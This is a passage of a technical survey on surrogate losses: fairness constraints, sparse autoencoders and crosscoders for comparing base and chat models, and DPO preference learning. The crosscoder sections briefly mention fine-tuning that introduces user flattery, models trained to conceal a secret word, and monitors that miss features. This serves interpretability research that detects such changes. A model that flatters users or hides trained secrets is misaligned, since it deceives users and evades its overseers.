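In the example with four applicants per group, $L = -1$ and $U = 2$, while the true gap is 0.5. If training could keep $U$ below a limit $\tau$ and $L$ above $-\tau$, the true gap would also lie between $-\tau$ and $\tau$.

No classifier can meet both limits when $\tau$ is below 1. Let $D = \bar f_A - \bar f_B$ be the difference in average scores. Since $\max(0, 1+f)$ is never less than $1+f$, the upper bound $U$ is at least $1 + D$, and by the same reasoning $L$ is at most $D - 1$. Keeping $U$ below $\tau$ therefore requires group B's average score to exceed group A's by at least $1-\tau$, while keeping $L$ above $-\tau$ requires group A's to exceed group B's by at least that much.

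Zhang and colleagues refine these bounds with a theory modeled on the one for calibrated losses. The refined bounds take account of $R$, the largest gap that any classifier could have on the data. For the hinge functions, the upper bound is at least $D + R$ and the lower bound is at most $D - R$, so the certified range is at least $2R$ wide, as wide as the range of all possible gaps. They calculate $R$ as 96.7 percentage points on Adult.

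Lohaus and colleagues found the same problem numerically. On a two-dimensional example, the constraints had no solution when the permitted gap was 1.13 or less in each direction, even though no real gap can exceed 1. They conclude that this kind of guarantee is often meaningless, because either no classifier satisfies the constraints or the limit is too loose to matter. The relaxation can still be useful without the guarantee. Zhang and colleagues adjusted the limits by hand and reached much smaller true gaps on Adult and the Dutch data than with the methods of Zafar and co-authors.

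### Searching for the penalty weight

The repair that Lohaus and colleagues propose, SearchFair, keeps a convex surrogate but doesn't rely on its value to measure fairness. It minimizes

$$L(f) + \lambda R_G(f) + \beta\,\Omega(f),$$

where $L$ is the average classification loss, $R_G$ is a convex approximation of the signed gap, and $\Omega$ penalizes complexity. If the unconstrained classifier favors group A, increasing the weight $\lambda$ moves it towards favoring group B.

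Lohaus and colleagues prove that the true gap in the population changes continuously with the weight $\lambda$. The main conditions are that the objective is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere, and that almost nobody has a score of exactly zero. If the gap is positive at one weight and negative at another, it is therefore zero at some weight in between.

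SearchFair finds this weight by binary search. It starts with the interval from $\lambda = 0$ to $\lambda = 1$, whose endpoints usually give gaps of opposite sign. At each step, it trains a classifier at the midpoint, measures the true gap on the sample by counting acceptances, and keeps the half of the interval in which the sign changes. Ten steps narrow the interval to a width of about 0.001.

A poor surrogate is less of a problem here than in a fixed constraint because it only has to move the gap from one sign to the other, though a better one may preserve more accuracy. The method takes about a dozen training runs instead of one. The strong convexity assumption excludes ordinary neural networks, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the resulting classifier will be accurate.

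In tests on six datasets, SearchFair consistently brought the gap close to zero. Among the methods that learned from the data, only one by Andrew Cotter and co-authors matched it. On Adult, every method that achieved demographic parity learned a nearly constant classifier, meaning one that gives almost everyone the same decision. A constant classifier satisfies demographic parity perfectly, so this loss of accuracy is not relaxation error.

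### Bounded surrogates

A different approach is to give up convexity and replace the indicator with a function that can't grow without limit. Yao and colleagues use the sigmoid

$$\sigma(wf) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-wf}},$$

where a larger $w$ makes the step from 0 to 1 steeper. An applicant with a score of 61 then counts for almost exactly 1. For the example with four applicants per group, the different substitutes give these averages:

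| Quantity averaged | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sigmoid, $w = 1$ | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Sigmoid, $w = 5$ | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Actual acceptance | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The bounded surrogate comes with a simple guarantee. If every applicant's sigmoid value lies within $\gamma$ of 0 or 1, on the side that matches the decision, each group's average is within $\gamma$ of its acceptance rate. A relaxed gap of at most $\epsilon$ then implies

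$$|G| \le \epsilon + 2\gamma.$$

Yao and colleagues state the bound as $\epsilon/2 + \gamma$, which is correct for a surrogate that ranges from −1 to 1 but not for this sigmoid. *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (Khatti, Robinson and Curtis, 2025) gives $\epsilon + \gamma$, which is also too small. If everyone in one group has a sigmoid value of 0.9 and everyone in the other has 0.1, then the relaxed gap is 0.8 and $\gamma = 0.1$, which add up to 0.9, but the true gap is 1.

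A few scores near the threshold weaken the guarantee only slightly in a large sample, because each applicant has a limited effect on the group's average. A steeper sigmoid leaves fewer such scores. For $\gamma = 0.01$, a score counts as near the threshold if it is within 4.6 of it when $w = 1$, but only if it is within 0.09 when $w = 50$.

As with the bounded losses for classification, a steeper sigmoid has a weaker gradient away from zero. At a score of 0.5, its slope is about 0.24 when $w = 1$ but less than one billionth when $w = 50$. *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (Padh, Antognini and colleagues, 2020) describes the same trade-off for a surrogate built from the hyperbolic tangent, $\tanh(c\max(0,f))$, as $c$ grows.

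In experiments on Adult, COMPAS and the bank data, Yao and colleagues found that their adjustable sigmoid gave smaller true gaps than the unbounded surrogates, and its results varied less between runs. They also tried repairing existing surrogates by multiplying one group's values by a correction factor. After each round of training, they recalculated the factor so that the relaxed gap equaled the true one. This improved fairness with the unbounded surrogates but sometimes slightly reduced it with the bounded ones.

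### Requested and achieved levels

A bounded surrogate still needs a training method that enforces the fairness limit. Khatti and colleagues use hard constraints, which the solution must satisfy, instead of a penalty whose weight has to be tuned. They require each group's acceptance rate to be at least $\delta$ times the other's. The four-fifths rule in US employment law corresponds to $\delta = 0.8$.

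They compared the sigmoid with a "smoothed step", a ramp with rounded corners that rises from about 0 at $-1/2$ to about 1 at $1/2$. For each requested $\delta$, they trained a model and calculated the level it achieved. With unscaled scores, models trained with the smoothed step nearly achieved the requested levels, while those trained with the sigmoid fell far short. When they multiplied the scores by 50 before applying either function, the requested and achieved levels matched closely.

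The sigmoid fails because it varies too little over the models' range of outputs. Those outputs lie between 0 and 1, so with an acceptance threshold of one half, their distance from the threshold is between −0.5 and 0.5. Over that range, the unscaled sigmoid only varies from 0.38 to 0.62. Even a model that accepts everyone in one group and nobody in the other would have a relaxed ratio of at least 0.61, although the true ratio is zero. Over the same distances, the smoothed step covers nearly the whole range from 0 to 1.

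Khatti and colleagues could also improve the true ratio by limiting the covariance, but the limit doesn't translate directly into a value of $\delta$, so an analyst has to find the right limit by trial. On a law school dataset, increasing the weight of a penalty on the smoothed step did not always reduce the unfairness, because the training problem became harder to solve.

The loss of accuracy depended on the data and on how many rules applied at once. With $\delta = 0.8$, accuracy was 90.1% on the law school data and 81.4% on Adult. Raising $\delta$ to 0.9 lowered the Adult figure to 80.8%. Keeping $\delta$ at 0.8 but adding another rule, which Khatti and colleagues call equal impact, lowered it to 75.7%, barely above the 75.6% a model would get by predicting that nobody earns more than $50,000. These figures are for the training data, but they report similar results on test data.

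Khatti and colleagues' results on Adult look much better than the near-constant classifiers that Lohaus and colleagues found, but the two tests differ. Khatti and colleagues allowed a ratio of 0.8 or 0.9 between acceptance rates and included the sensitive attribute in the model's inputs. Lohaus and colleagues required exact parity and removed that attribute from the inputs.

The smoothed step also took longer to train on Adult, averaging 380 minutes per run, compared with 217 for the sigmoid and 149 for the covariance constraint. On the smaller law school problem, which used a linear model, all three took about 11 minutes. Because the smoothed problem is not convex, there is no general guarantee that training will find the most accurate model that meets the limit.

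### Using the true constraint during training

*Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization* (Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan, 2018) uses a surrogate for the constraint only where training needs a slope. The usual way to enforce a constraint is to add its violation to the loss with an adjustable weight, called a Lagrange multiplier. Training alternates between changing the model's parameters to lower this total and raising the multiplier while the constraint is violated. Only the parameter update needs the constraint's slope, so only that step uses the surrogate. The multiplier update uses the value of the real constraint, which is easy to obtain by counting.

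Let $g(\theta)$ be the true violation for parameters $\theta$, and let $\tilde g(\theta)$ be a smooth function that is never smaller. In simplified form, with step sizes $a$ and $b$, the two updates are

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - a\,\nabla\big(L(\theta)+\lambda\,\tilde g(\theta)\big), \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + b\,g(\theta)\big).$$

When the average scores are equal, the hinge bound $U$ is at least 1, even if the acceptance rates are equal too. A multiplier based on $U$ would therefore keep growing and push the classifier towards favoring group B, while one based on the true gap stops growing once the gap is within the limit. Cotter and colleagues argue that the true gap is the right target, because a legal limit applies to the number of positive decisions rather than to a relaxed version of it.

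Cotter and colleagues' method works with neural networks, but its guarantee applies to a random mixture of models. The two updates optimize different functions, so training may never settle on one model that works for both. They prove that a suitable mixture nearly satisfies the true constraints on average and has nearly the lowest loss. With $m$ constraints, the mixture needs at most $m+1$ models. Demographic parity limits the gap in both directions, so it counts as two constraints, and the mixture needs at most three models.

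For each applicant, the system picks one of these models at random. If it is equally likely to pick a model that favors A by 10 points or one that favors B by 10 points, the average gap is zero, but neither model is fair on its own. Two identical applicants may also receive different decisions. The proof also assumes a procedure that can nearly minimize a non-convex function. In practice, developers use stochastic gradient descent, which isn't guaranteed to do so.

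### Thresholds and new applicants

Another way to satisfy the true constraint is to keep the trained scores and choose a separate acceptance threshold for each group. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) sets these thresholds with a single parameter. It proves that, under its assumptions, exactly one value of the parameter satisfies the demographic parity constraint, and that the same holds for equality of opportunity and for predictive equality, which compares false positive rates. Fairness is then easy to adjust after training, but the system needs each applicant's group when it makes the decision, which the method of Lohaus and colleagues does not require.

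Even a classifier that satisfies the true constraint on its training data may violate it on new applicants. Cotter and colleagues leave this problem to other work. For a classifier fixed in advance, Yao and colleagues show that the standard error of the measured gap is at most

$$\frac12\sqrt{\frac1{N_A}+\frac1{N_B}}.$$

The standard error of the measured gap depends mostly on the size of the smaller group. The bank data has 39,210 people in one age group and 1,978 in the other, so a random quarter held out for testing contains only about 500 people from the smaller group. The standard error can then be as large as 2.3 percentage points, even though the test set has more than 10,000 people.

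## Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders: weakened features and false differences

Interpretability researchers use the L1 penalty to study what happens inside language models. For each token (a word or part of a word), every layer of a model produces an activation, which is a long list of numbers. The individual numbers rarely have a clear meaning. A common hypothesis is that the model represents each concept, or feature, as a direction in the space of possible activations. This would let the model store far more features than the list has numbers, as long as only a few are present at once.

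A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these features. It is a small network that rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers call each learned feature a latent, and they try to name it by looking at the texts on which it is active. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the standard design. An encoder computes the strengths of the latents from an activation $x$, and a decoder uses them to reconstruct it:

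$$f(x) = \operatorname{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat x = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j.$$

Here $d_j$ is the direction of latent $j$, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The aim is an accurate reconstruction from few active latents. The number of active latents is a count, so training minimizes a surrogate instead:

$$\lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j(x).$$

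Every direction must have length 1. Otherwise training could halve the strengths and double the directions' lengths, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction or the number of active latents.

If the directions are fixed, finding the best strengths for one activation is a lasso problem with non-negative coefficients. But a sparse autoencoder also learns the directions, which makes the whole problem non-convex, and it must use a single encoder to compute the strengths for every activation.

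### Shrinkage

Suppose an activation contains one feature of strength 1, the dictionary has exactly the right direction for it, and $\lambda = 1$. The loss is then

$$(1-f)^2 + f.$$

Its slope is $-2(1-f) + 1$, which is zero at $f = 1/2$, so the autoencoder learns to report half the true strength.

In general, a feature of strength $g$ shrinks to $g - \lambda/2$, and a feature weaker than $\lambda/2$ disappears. This is soft thresholding again, with $\lambda/2$ in place of $\lambda$ because the squared error here has no factor of one half. *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* (Wright and Sharkey, 2024) measured the effect on the six layers of Pythia-70m, a small language model. In the first five layers, the reconstructions were on average 84% to 89% as long as the original activations. In the last layer, they were almost the same length.

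More training text doesn't solve this problem. An analyst using the lasso can lower the penalty as data accumulate, but here $\lambda$ controls how many latents are active on each token, and lowering it activates more of them no matter how much text is available.

Wright and Sharkey's repair resembles refitting a lasso. They froze the trained encoder, gave each latent an adjustable scale, and trained the scales and decoder without the penalty. The same latents stayed active, but their contributions could grow. This reduced the reconstruction error by about 9%. Replacing the model's activations with reconstructions makes its text predictions worse, and the repair removed 24% of that damage. When they also retrained the encoder, many more latents became active, so the decomposition was no longer sparse.

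They also found that the latents that were active most often needed the largest increases in scale. The one-feature calculation does not predict this, because its formula doesn't include how often a feature occurs.

### Separating presence from strength

The encoder of a standard sparse autoencoder determines which latents are active and estimates how strong they are. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues point out that only the first task needs a sparsity penalty. Their gated sparse autoencoder uses a binary gate to determine whether each latent is active and calculates its strength separately. The two calculations share most of their weights, but each has its own scale and offset.

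The gate jumps from 0 to 1, so it has no useful slope. Training instead applies the L1 penalty to the positive values that enter the gate, and trains these values to give a good reconstruction when a frozen copy of the decoder uses them as strengths. This keeps the L1 surrogate but no longer applies it directly to the strengths in the final reconstruction. Gated autoencoders showed almost no shrinkage and needed about half as many active latents for similar reconstruction quality, though each training step took up to 50% more computation.

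Correct activation strengths explain only a small part of the gated autoencoder's improvement. To test this, Rajamanoharan and colleagues took a standard autoencoder, froze its directions, and learned a new scale and offset for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but left most of the gap to the gated design. The L1 penalty had evidently also made the learned directions worse, which rescaling cannot fix.

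In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) removed the penalty. Their TopK autoencoder keeps the $k$ largest encoder outputs for each token, sets the rest to zero, and trains only on reconstruction error. The user sets the number of active latents directly instead of searching for a suitable $\lambda$. A latent that is never among the top $k$ gets no gradient and stops learning. Without countermeasures, this happened to up to 90% of the latents. With two changes to training, only 7% were inactive in an autoencoder with 16 million latents trained on GPT-4 activations.

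*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) presents a JumpReLU design in which each latent has its own learned threshold $\theta_j$. As in hard thresholding, an encoder output below the threshold becomes zero, and one above it stays unchanged. The training objective penalizes L0 directly, by adding $\lambda$ times the number of active latents.

For a single activation, that count has no slope with respect to the threshold. The average over many activations does have one, because raising the threshold slightly switches off the few outputs just above it. Let $\pi_j$ be the encoder output of latent $j$, $p_j$ its probability density, and $I_j$ the increase in squared error when the latent switches off. The slope of the average loss is

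$$\big(\mathbb{E}[I_j \mid \pi_j = \theta_j] - \lambda\big)\, p_j(\theta_j).$$

The threshold should therefore rise as long as switching off a borderline latent reduces the penalty more than it increases the error. Training estimates the objective's slope with respect to the threshold from outputs in a narrow window around it. The estimate is noisy if the window is too narrow and biased if it is too wide. As in the two-player method for fairness constraints, only the slope is approximated, and the objective still uses the true count.

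TopK has the drawback that every token gets exactly $k$ latents, whether it is simple or complicated. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) relaxes this by keeping the $nk$ largest outputs across a batch of $n$ tokens, so complicated tokens can use more latents than simple ones. The designs differ as follows:

| Design | When a latent is active | What the sparsity penalty depends on |
|---|---|---|
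| Standard (L1) | Its encoder output is positive | The strength of every active latent |
| Gated | Its gate is open | The values entering the gates |
| JumpReLU | Its output exceeds its own threshold | The number of active latents |
| TopK | Its output is among the $k$ largest for the token | No penalty, since $k$ is fixed |
| BatchTopK | Its output is among the $nk$ largest in the batch | No penalty, since the average is fixed |

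### Re-optimizing the strengths

Gao and colleagues also tested for shrinkage directly. They recorded which latents were active, kept the decoder fixed, and searched for the strengths that gave the best reconstruction. If an autoencoder shrinks its strengths, the best strengths should be larger on average than the ones it produced. They were larger for the standard design but not for TopK.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, July 2026) repeated the test on a small artificial network whose true features are known. The network compresses 32 features into 8 numbers and represents 22 of them well. Bal trained an L1 and a TopK autoencoder on it, each with 128 latents and about four active at a time, then re-optimized the latents' strengths on 5000 new activations.

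For the L1 autoencoder, this closed 91% of the reconstruction gap and raised the strengths by 22.5% on average. For TopK, the error also fell by 65%, but the average strength changed by only 0.05%, so the encoder's original estimates were too high about as much as too low. An L1 autoencoder systematically understates strengths, which matters if a researcher compares them across inputs or sets an alarm threshold.

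The L1 design also learned fewer of the right directions. Over three training runs, TopK closely matched all 22 features, while L1 matched 77% on average. But a latent can closely match a feature's direction and still fail to detect the feature. In a TopK autoencoder that had matched all 22, two of the matching latents were never active when their feature was present. The network had stored these two features as the exact opposites of two others. The autoencoder had learned one direction for each pair, and its encoder only passes positive values. A monitor that relied on those latents would miss both features.

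### Comparing two models with a crosscoder

Developers usually turn a base model, which has only learned to predict text, into a chat model by fine-tuning it (training it further on more specific data). Fine-tuning can also introduce unwanted behavior, such as flattering the user. A list of what fine-tuning changed could be much easier to inspect than the whole model.

Jack Lindsey and co-authors introduced crosscoders for this purpose in 2024. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on both models at once. Each latent has one strength $f_j$ but two directions, $d_j^{\text{base}}$ and $d_j^{\text{chat}}$, which reconstruct the two models' activations. The original version uses the penalty

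$$\lambda \sum_j f_j \big(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\big).$$

The directions no longer have a fixed length, because their relative length is supposed to show where a feature exists. The usual index is

$$\Delta_j = \frac12\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert, \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert)}\right).$$

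An index near 0.5 indicates a shared feature. If the base direction has zero length, the index is 1, which researchers took as a sign that the feature was new in the chat model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) shows that the L1 penalty can also produce an index of 1 for features that exist in both models.

They call one cause complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model. If the latent contributes $a$ to the chat reconstruction and $b$ to the base reconstruction, the loss with $\lambda = 0.8$ is

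$$(1-a)^2 + (0.3-b)^2 + 0.8(a+b).$$

Each contribution shrinks by 0.4, so $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0$. The index is therefore 1, and the feature appears to be absent from the base model. With the true strengths, the index would be 0.85, below the cutoff of 0.9 that Minder and colleagues use for "chat-only" latents.

The other cause is latent decoupling. Suppose a feature is equally strong in both models. A crosscoder can represent it with one shared latent, or with a chat-only latent and a base-only latent that are always active together. Both options give the same reconstructions and the same L1 penalty, since the lengths of the decoder vectors add up to the same total. An L0 penalty would be lower for the shared latent because it counts one latent instead of two. The L1 relaxation removes this advantage, so training may produce the pair, and a researcher would then report two differences where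 there are none.

### The latent scaling test

To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues measure how much of a supposedly chat-only latent is present in the base model's activations. They find the multiple of the latent that best fits these activations $h^{\text{base}}$:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \lVert \beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\rVert^2.$$

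They calculate $\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$ in the same way and divide the base model's value by it. A ratio near zero means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near one means it is equally present in both models. In the example above, the latent contributes 0.6 to the chat reconstruction. Scaling 0.6 to the true strengths, 0.3 in the base model and 1 in the chat model, takes factors of 0.5 and 1.67, whose ratio is 0.3. The test recovers the true relative strength even though the crosscoder had set the base direction to zero.

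Repeating the calculation separately on the reconstructions and the reconstruction errors shows which problem occurred. After complete shrinkage, the missing feature remains in the base model's reconstruction error. In the example, the penalty leaves 0.3 unexplained in the base model and 0.4 in the chat model, so the error ratio is 0.75. After latent decoupling, other latents reconstruct the feature in the base model, so the reconstruction ratio is high. Minder and colleagues accept a latent as chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

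They applied the test to a crosscoder for the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. With the L1 penalty, 3176 latents looked unique to the chat model. Most of them failed the test and were artifacts of the loss. Many had reconstruction ratios as high as those of latents known to be shared. L1 crosscoders trained by a different group showed similar effects.

### The BatchTopK comparison

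Minder and colleagues then trained a BatchTopK crosscoder on the same models, with the same average of 100 active latents. Its training loss doesn't penalize the length of a direction, so keeping a weak base contribution doesn't increase the loss. Splitting a shared feature into two latents also uses two of the limited number of active latents instead of one. This crosscoder found fewer chat-only latents, but most of them passed the test. Among the 3176 latents with the highest index in each crosscoder, BatchTopK had more genuine chat-only latents at every cutoff they tried.

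Passing this test doesn't show that a latent affects the model's behavior. To test for that effect, they added the chat contributions of a chosen set of latents to the base model's activations and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They measured how far the resulting predictions were from the chat model's own using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. If the latents capture what fine-tuning changed, adding them should reduce the divergence.

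The 3176 latents in each crosscoder were ranked by the index, and the top and bottom halves were tested separately. With BatchTopK, the top half reduced the divergence over nine early tokens of the response by 50%, and the bottom half by only 6%. With L1, the top half did no better than the bottom half, and sometimes worse. Ranking the L1 latents by latent scaling instead identified a half that did almost as well as the best BatchTopK half.

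Adding all the latents reduced the divergence by about 78% with either crosscoder. The L1 crosscoder therefore captured as much of the difference between the models as the BatchTopK crosscoder did, but its index identified the wrong latents.

Many of the BatchTopK latents had clear meanings. One was active when the user stated something false, another when the user asked about the model's own feelings, and several when the model was about to refuse a request. About 40% of the chat-only latents were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Using the chat model's activations at these markers, without any crosscoder, reduced the divergence at least as much as the top half of the latents did.

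Over full responses, the part of the chat activations that the crosscoders failed to reconstruct contained at least as much information about chat behavior as the part they captured. Minder and colleagues studied only the middle layers of small models, and mostly chat-only latents. Their method also can't distinguish chat-only latents that represent new concepts from those that represent old concepts that have become active in different situations.

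Later work often uses the same design. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) uses BatchTopK with 200 active latents to compare models from different developers. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) uses it to compare ordinary models with mixture-of-experts models, which run only some of their parameters on each token.

### Choosing the wrong number of latents

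Fixing the number of active latents removes shrinkage, but the researcher has to choose that number. Suppose features A and B point in perpendicular directions and have strength 1. A third of the activations contain only A, a third only B, and a third both. The average number of features per activation is $4/3$, but the autoencoder is allowed to use only one latent for each activation.

With the correct directions, the autoencoder reconstructs the single features perfectly but misses one feature whenever both are present, so the average squared error is $1/3$. If the second latent instead points along $0.85B + 0.53A$, it fits B alone slightly less well but fits the combination much better, and the average error falls to 0.13. Training to minimize this error therefore pushes the second latent toward a mix of the two features.

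*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) demonstrates this with artificial data. In one experiment, an average of two out of five features were active at a time. A BatchTopK autoencoder with an average of two active latents learned the features perfectly. With an average of 1.8, training moved the latents away from the correct directions, even though they had started there. When one feature tended to occur with the others, their latents absorbed some of it, and when it tended to occur without them, their latents absorbed a negative amount. For example, a latent for French poetry might include a small negative amount of a Harry Potter feature.

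In a larger experiment with 50 features, 11 of them active on average, an autoencoder limited to five active latents had a squared error of 2.73, while one with the correct directions and the same limit had an error of 4.88. Researchers often compare designs by reconstruction error at a given number of active latents, and here they would choose the incorrect autoencoder. Allowing too many active latents also mixed features but left many latents correct, while allowing too few affected every latent. An autoencoder that started with too few did not fully recover when the limit later rose to the correct number.

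This problem arises because accurate reconstruction with few latents is only a proxy for finding the features that the model uses. It is not relaxation error, since BatchTopK controls the number of active latents exactly and the mixed directions do give the better reconstruction.

The true features of a real model are unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indirect check. Mixed latents tend to overlap, so they measure the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of latent directions, which is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for parallel ones. In the artificial data, this average was lowest at the correct number of active latents. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply below about 200 active latents, and latents were also most useful for classifying text at around 200. Many public autoencoders use fewer than 100. The curve can be nearly flat over a wide range,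 so the check is better at ruling out numbers that are too low than at finding the best one.

Minder and colleagues' crosscoders used 100 active latents on Gemma 2 2B. If a crosscoder needs about as many active latents as an autoencoder for the same model, some of their chat-specific latents may also be mixtures of features.

*Feature Hedging* (2025) shows that a dictionary with too few latents in total has a similar problem. Another distortion comes from rewarding sparsity itself. Suppose a model has a feature for dogs and another for poodles. An accurate description of a text about poodles needs both, but an autoencoder can activate one fewer latent by including the dog direction in the poodle latent and leaving the dog latent off. Anyone who relies on the dog latent to detect dogs will then miss the poodles. *A is for Absorption* (2024) found this pattern in a small BatchTopK autoencoder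 with no L1 penalty.

### What the L1 penalty was useful for

The L1 penalty also discourages an autoencoder from splitting one direction across several latents, an effect that fixed-count designs such as TopK lose. In the middle layers of many language models, a single direction accounts for most of the variation in the activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports shares of 70% to 99.9% in ten models. An autoencoder can reconstruct a strength of 10 along this direction with one latent aligned with it. It can also use two latents at 60 degrees on either side, each with a strength of 10, because their sideways parts cancel. The L1 penalty favors the single latent because its total strength is 10 instead of 20. TopK favors neither solution as long as both fit within the limit of $k$ latents.

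As a result, TopK autoencoders trained from different random starting points split this direction differently. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much the model's predictions worsened without them. On GPT-2, only 6.4% of the 50 most important latents had a close match in another training run. Adding an L1 penalty to TopK raised this to 94.9%, while the number of active latents and the reconstruction error changed by less than 1%. A small L1 penalty can therefore be worth keeping even when another mechanism controls how many latents are active.

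A more direct solution, used by Delisle and Tan, is to remove the dominant direction before training and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of important latents with a match from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. On crosscoders for Pythia-1.4B, the share rose from 3–4% to 83–93%. The problem is probably a smaller concern for the comparison by Minder and colleagues, because Gemma 2 2B is one of the least affected models.

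### Differences too small to earn a latent

A fixed-count crosscoder can miss real differences between models, a different error from the false differences that an L1 crosscoder produces. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong et al., 2026) studies models fine-tuned on narrow data to have one unusual trait, such as a false belief or a secret word to conceal. Such training can change behavior substantially while changing the activations only slightly and on few tokens. Representing the change then does little to reduce the reconstruction error, so the crosscoder uses its limited number of active features for what both models share.

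Their remedy is to reserve places for differences. They set aside 80% of the latents for features that the models do not share, with a separate and smaller limit on how many can be active. They also add a loss that requires these latents to predict the difference between the two models' activations:

$$\big\lVert (x^{\text{ft}} - x^{\text{base}}) - (W_{\text{ft}} - W_{\text{base}})\, z_\Delta \big\rVert^2.$$

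Here $z_\Delta$ contains the strengths of the reserved latents, and the columns of $W_{\text{ft}}$ and $W_{\text{base}}$ are the directions for the fine-tuned and base models. The shared latents don't appear in this term, so they can't account for the difference.

Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten fine-tuned models. For each one, they took the three reserved latents that looked most specific to fine-tuning and added or subtracted their directions while the model ran. This could strengthen or suppress the trained behavior more than earlier crosscoders could. The fraction of variance explained stayed within about 1 to 2 percentage points of a standard crosscoder's. The new method did about as well as the Activation Difference Lens, which examines the difference between the two models' activations without learning a dictionary.

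## Preference learning: a logistic loss in place of correct ranking

Turning a base model into a chat model usually includes training on human preferences. A labeler reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. A model that learns from such pairs should score the chosen answer above the rejected one as often as possible. The number of misordered pairs is discrete, so developers minimize a logistic loss instead.

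### From pairs of answers to a loss

The loss comes from a model of choice that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a reward $r(x,y)$, and that a labeler prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Only the difference between the rewards matters. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. If the labeler chose $y^+$ and rejected $y^-$, the negative logarithm of that choice's probability is

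$$\log(1+e^{-m}), \qquad m = r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-).$$

This is the logistic loss from binary classification, with the difference in scores as the margin.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses this loss in the first of two stages, to train a reward model that scores answers. The second stage adjusts the language model to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

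where $\pi$ is the language model's probability distribution over answers, called its policy, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy before this training. The KL term, a Kullback-Leibler divergence, penalizes drift from the old policy, and $\beta$ sets its weight.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and co-authors introduced in 2023, merges the two stages. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, give a short derivation. If the policy can be any distribution, the second stage has the exact solution $\pi(y|x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}/Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

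$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for both answers, so it cancels in the margin. DPO inserts the rest into the logistic loss and trains the policy on the pairs directly:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)}\right).$$

DPO therefore ranks a pair correctly if training has raised the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. Suppose the old policy gave the chosen answer a probability of 2% and the rejected one 4%, and the new policy gives them 1% and 1.5%. The ratio of chosen to rejected has risen from 0.5 to 0.67, so the ranking is correct, even though the chosen answer has become less likely and is still less likely than the rejected one. For this reason, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Statistical Learning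 Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that ranking accuracy alone does not establish that a model writes better answers. Viano and colleagues add that a pair doesn't record whether both answers were good, both were bad, or one was much better. Both problems are proxy errors, and they would remain even if training minimized the number of misranked pairs exactly.

### What a small loss guarantees

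Ranking pairs is a classification problem in which the input is a prompt with two answers and the label is the labeler's choice. Let $f(x,y,y')$ be any function that predicts $y$ as the preferred answer when it is positive. Let $P(f)$ be its accuracy, with half credit for ties, and $L(f)$ its average logistic loss, and let a star mark the best value that any function can reach. Wills and colleagues show that the usual calibration theory then gives

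$$P^* - P(f) \le \sqrt{2\,\big(L(f) - L^*\big)}.$$

An excess loss of 0.02 therefore allows an accuracy at most 0.2, or 20 percentage points, below the best possible.

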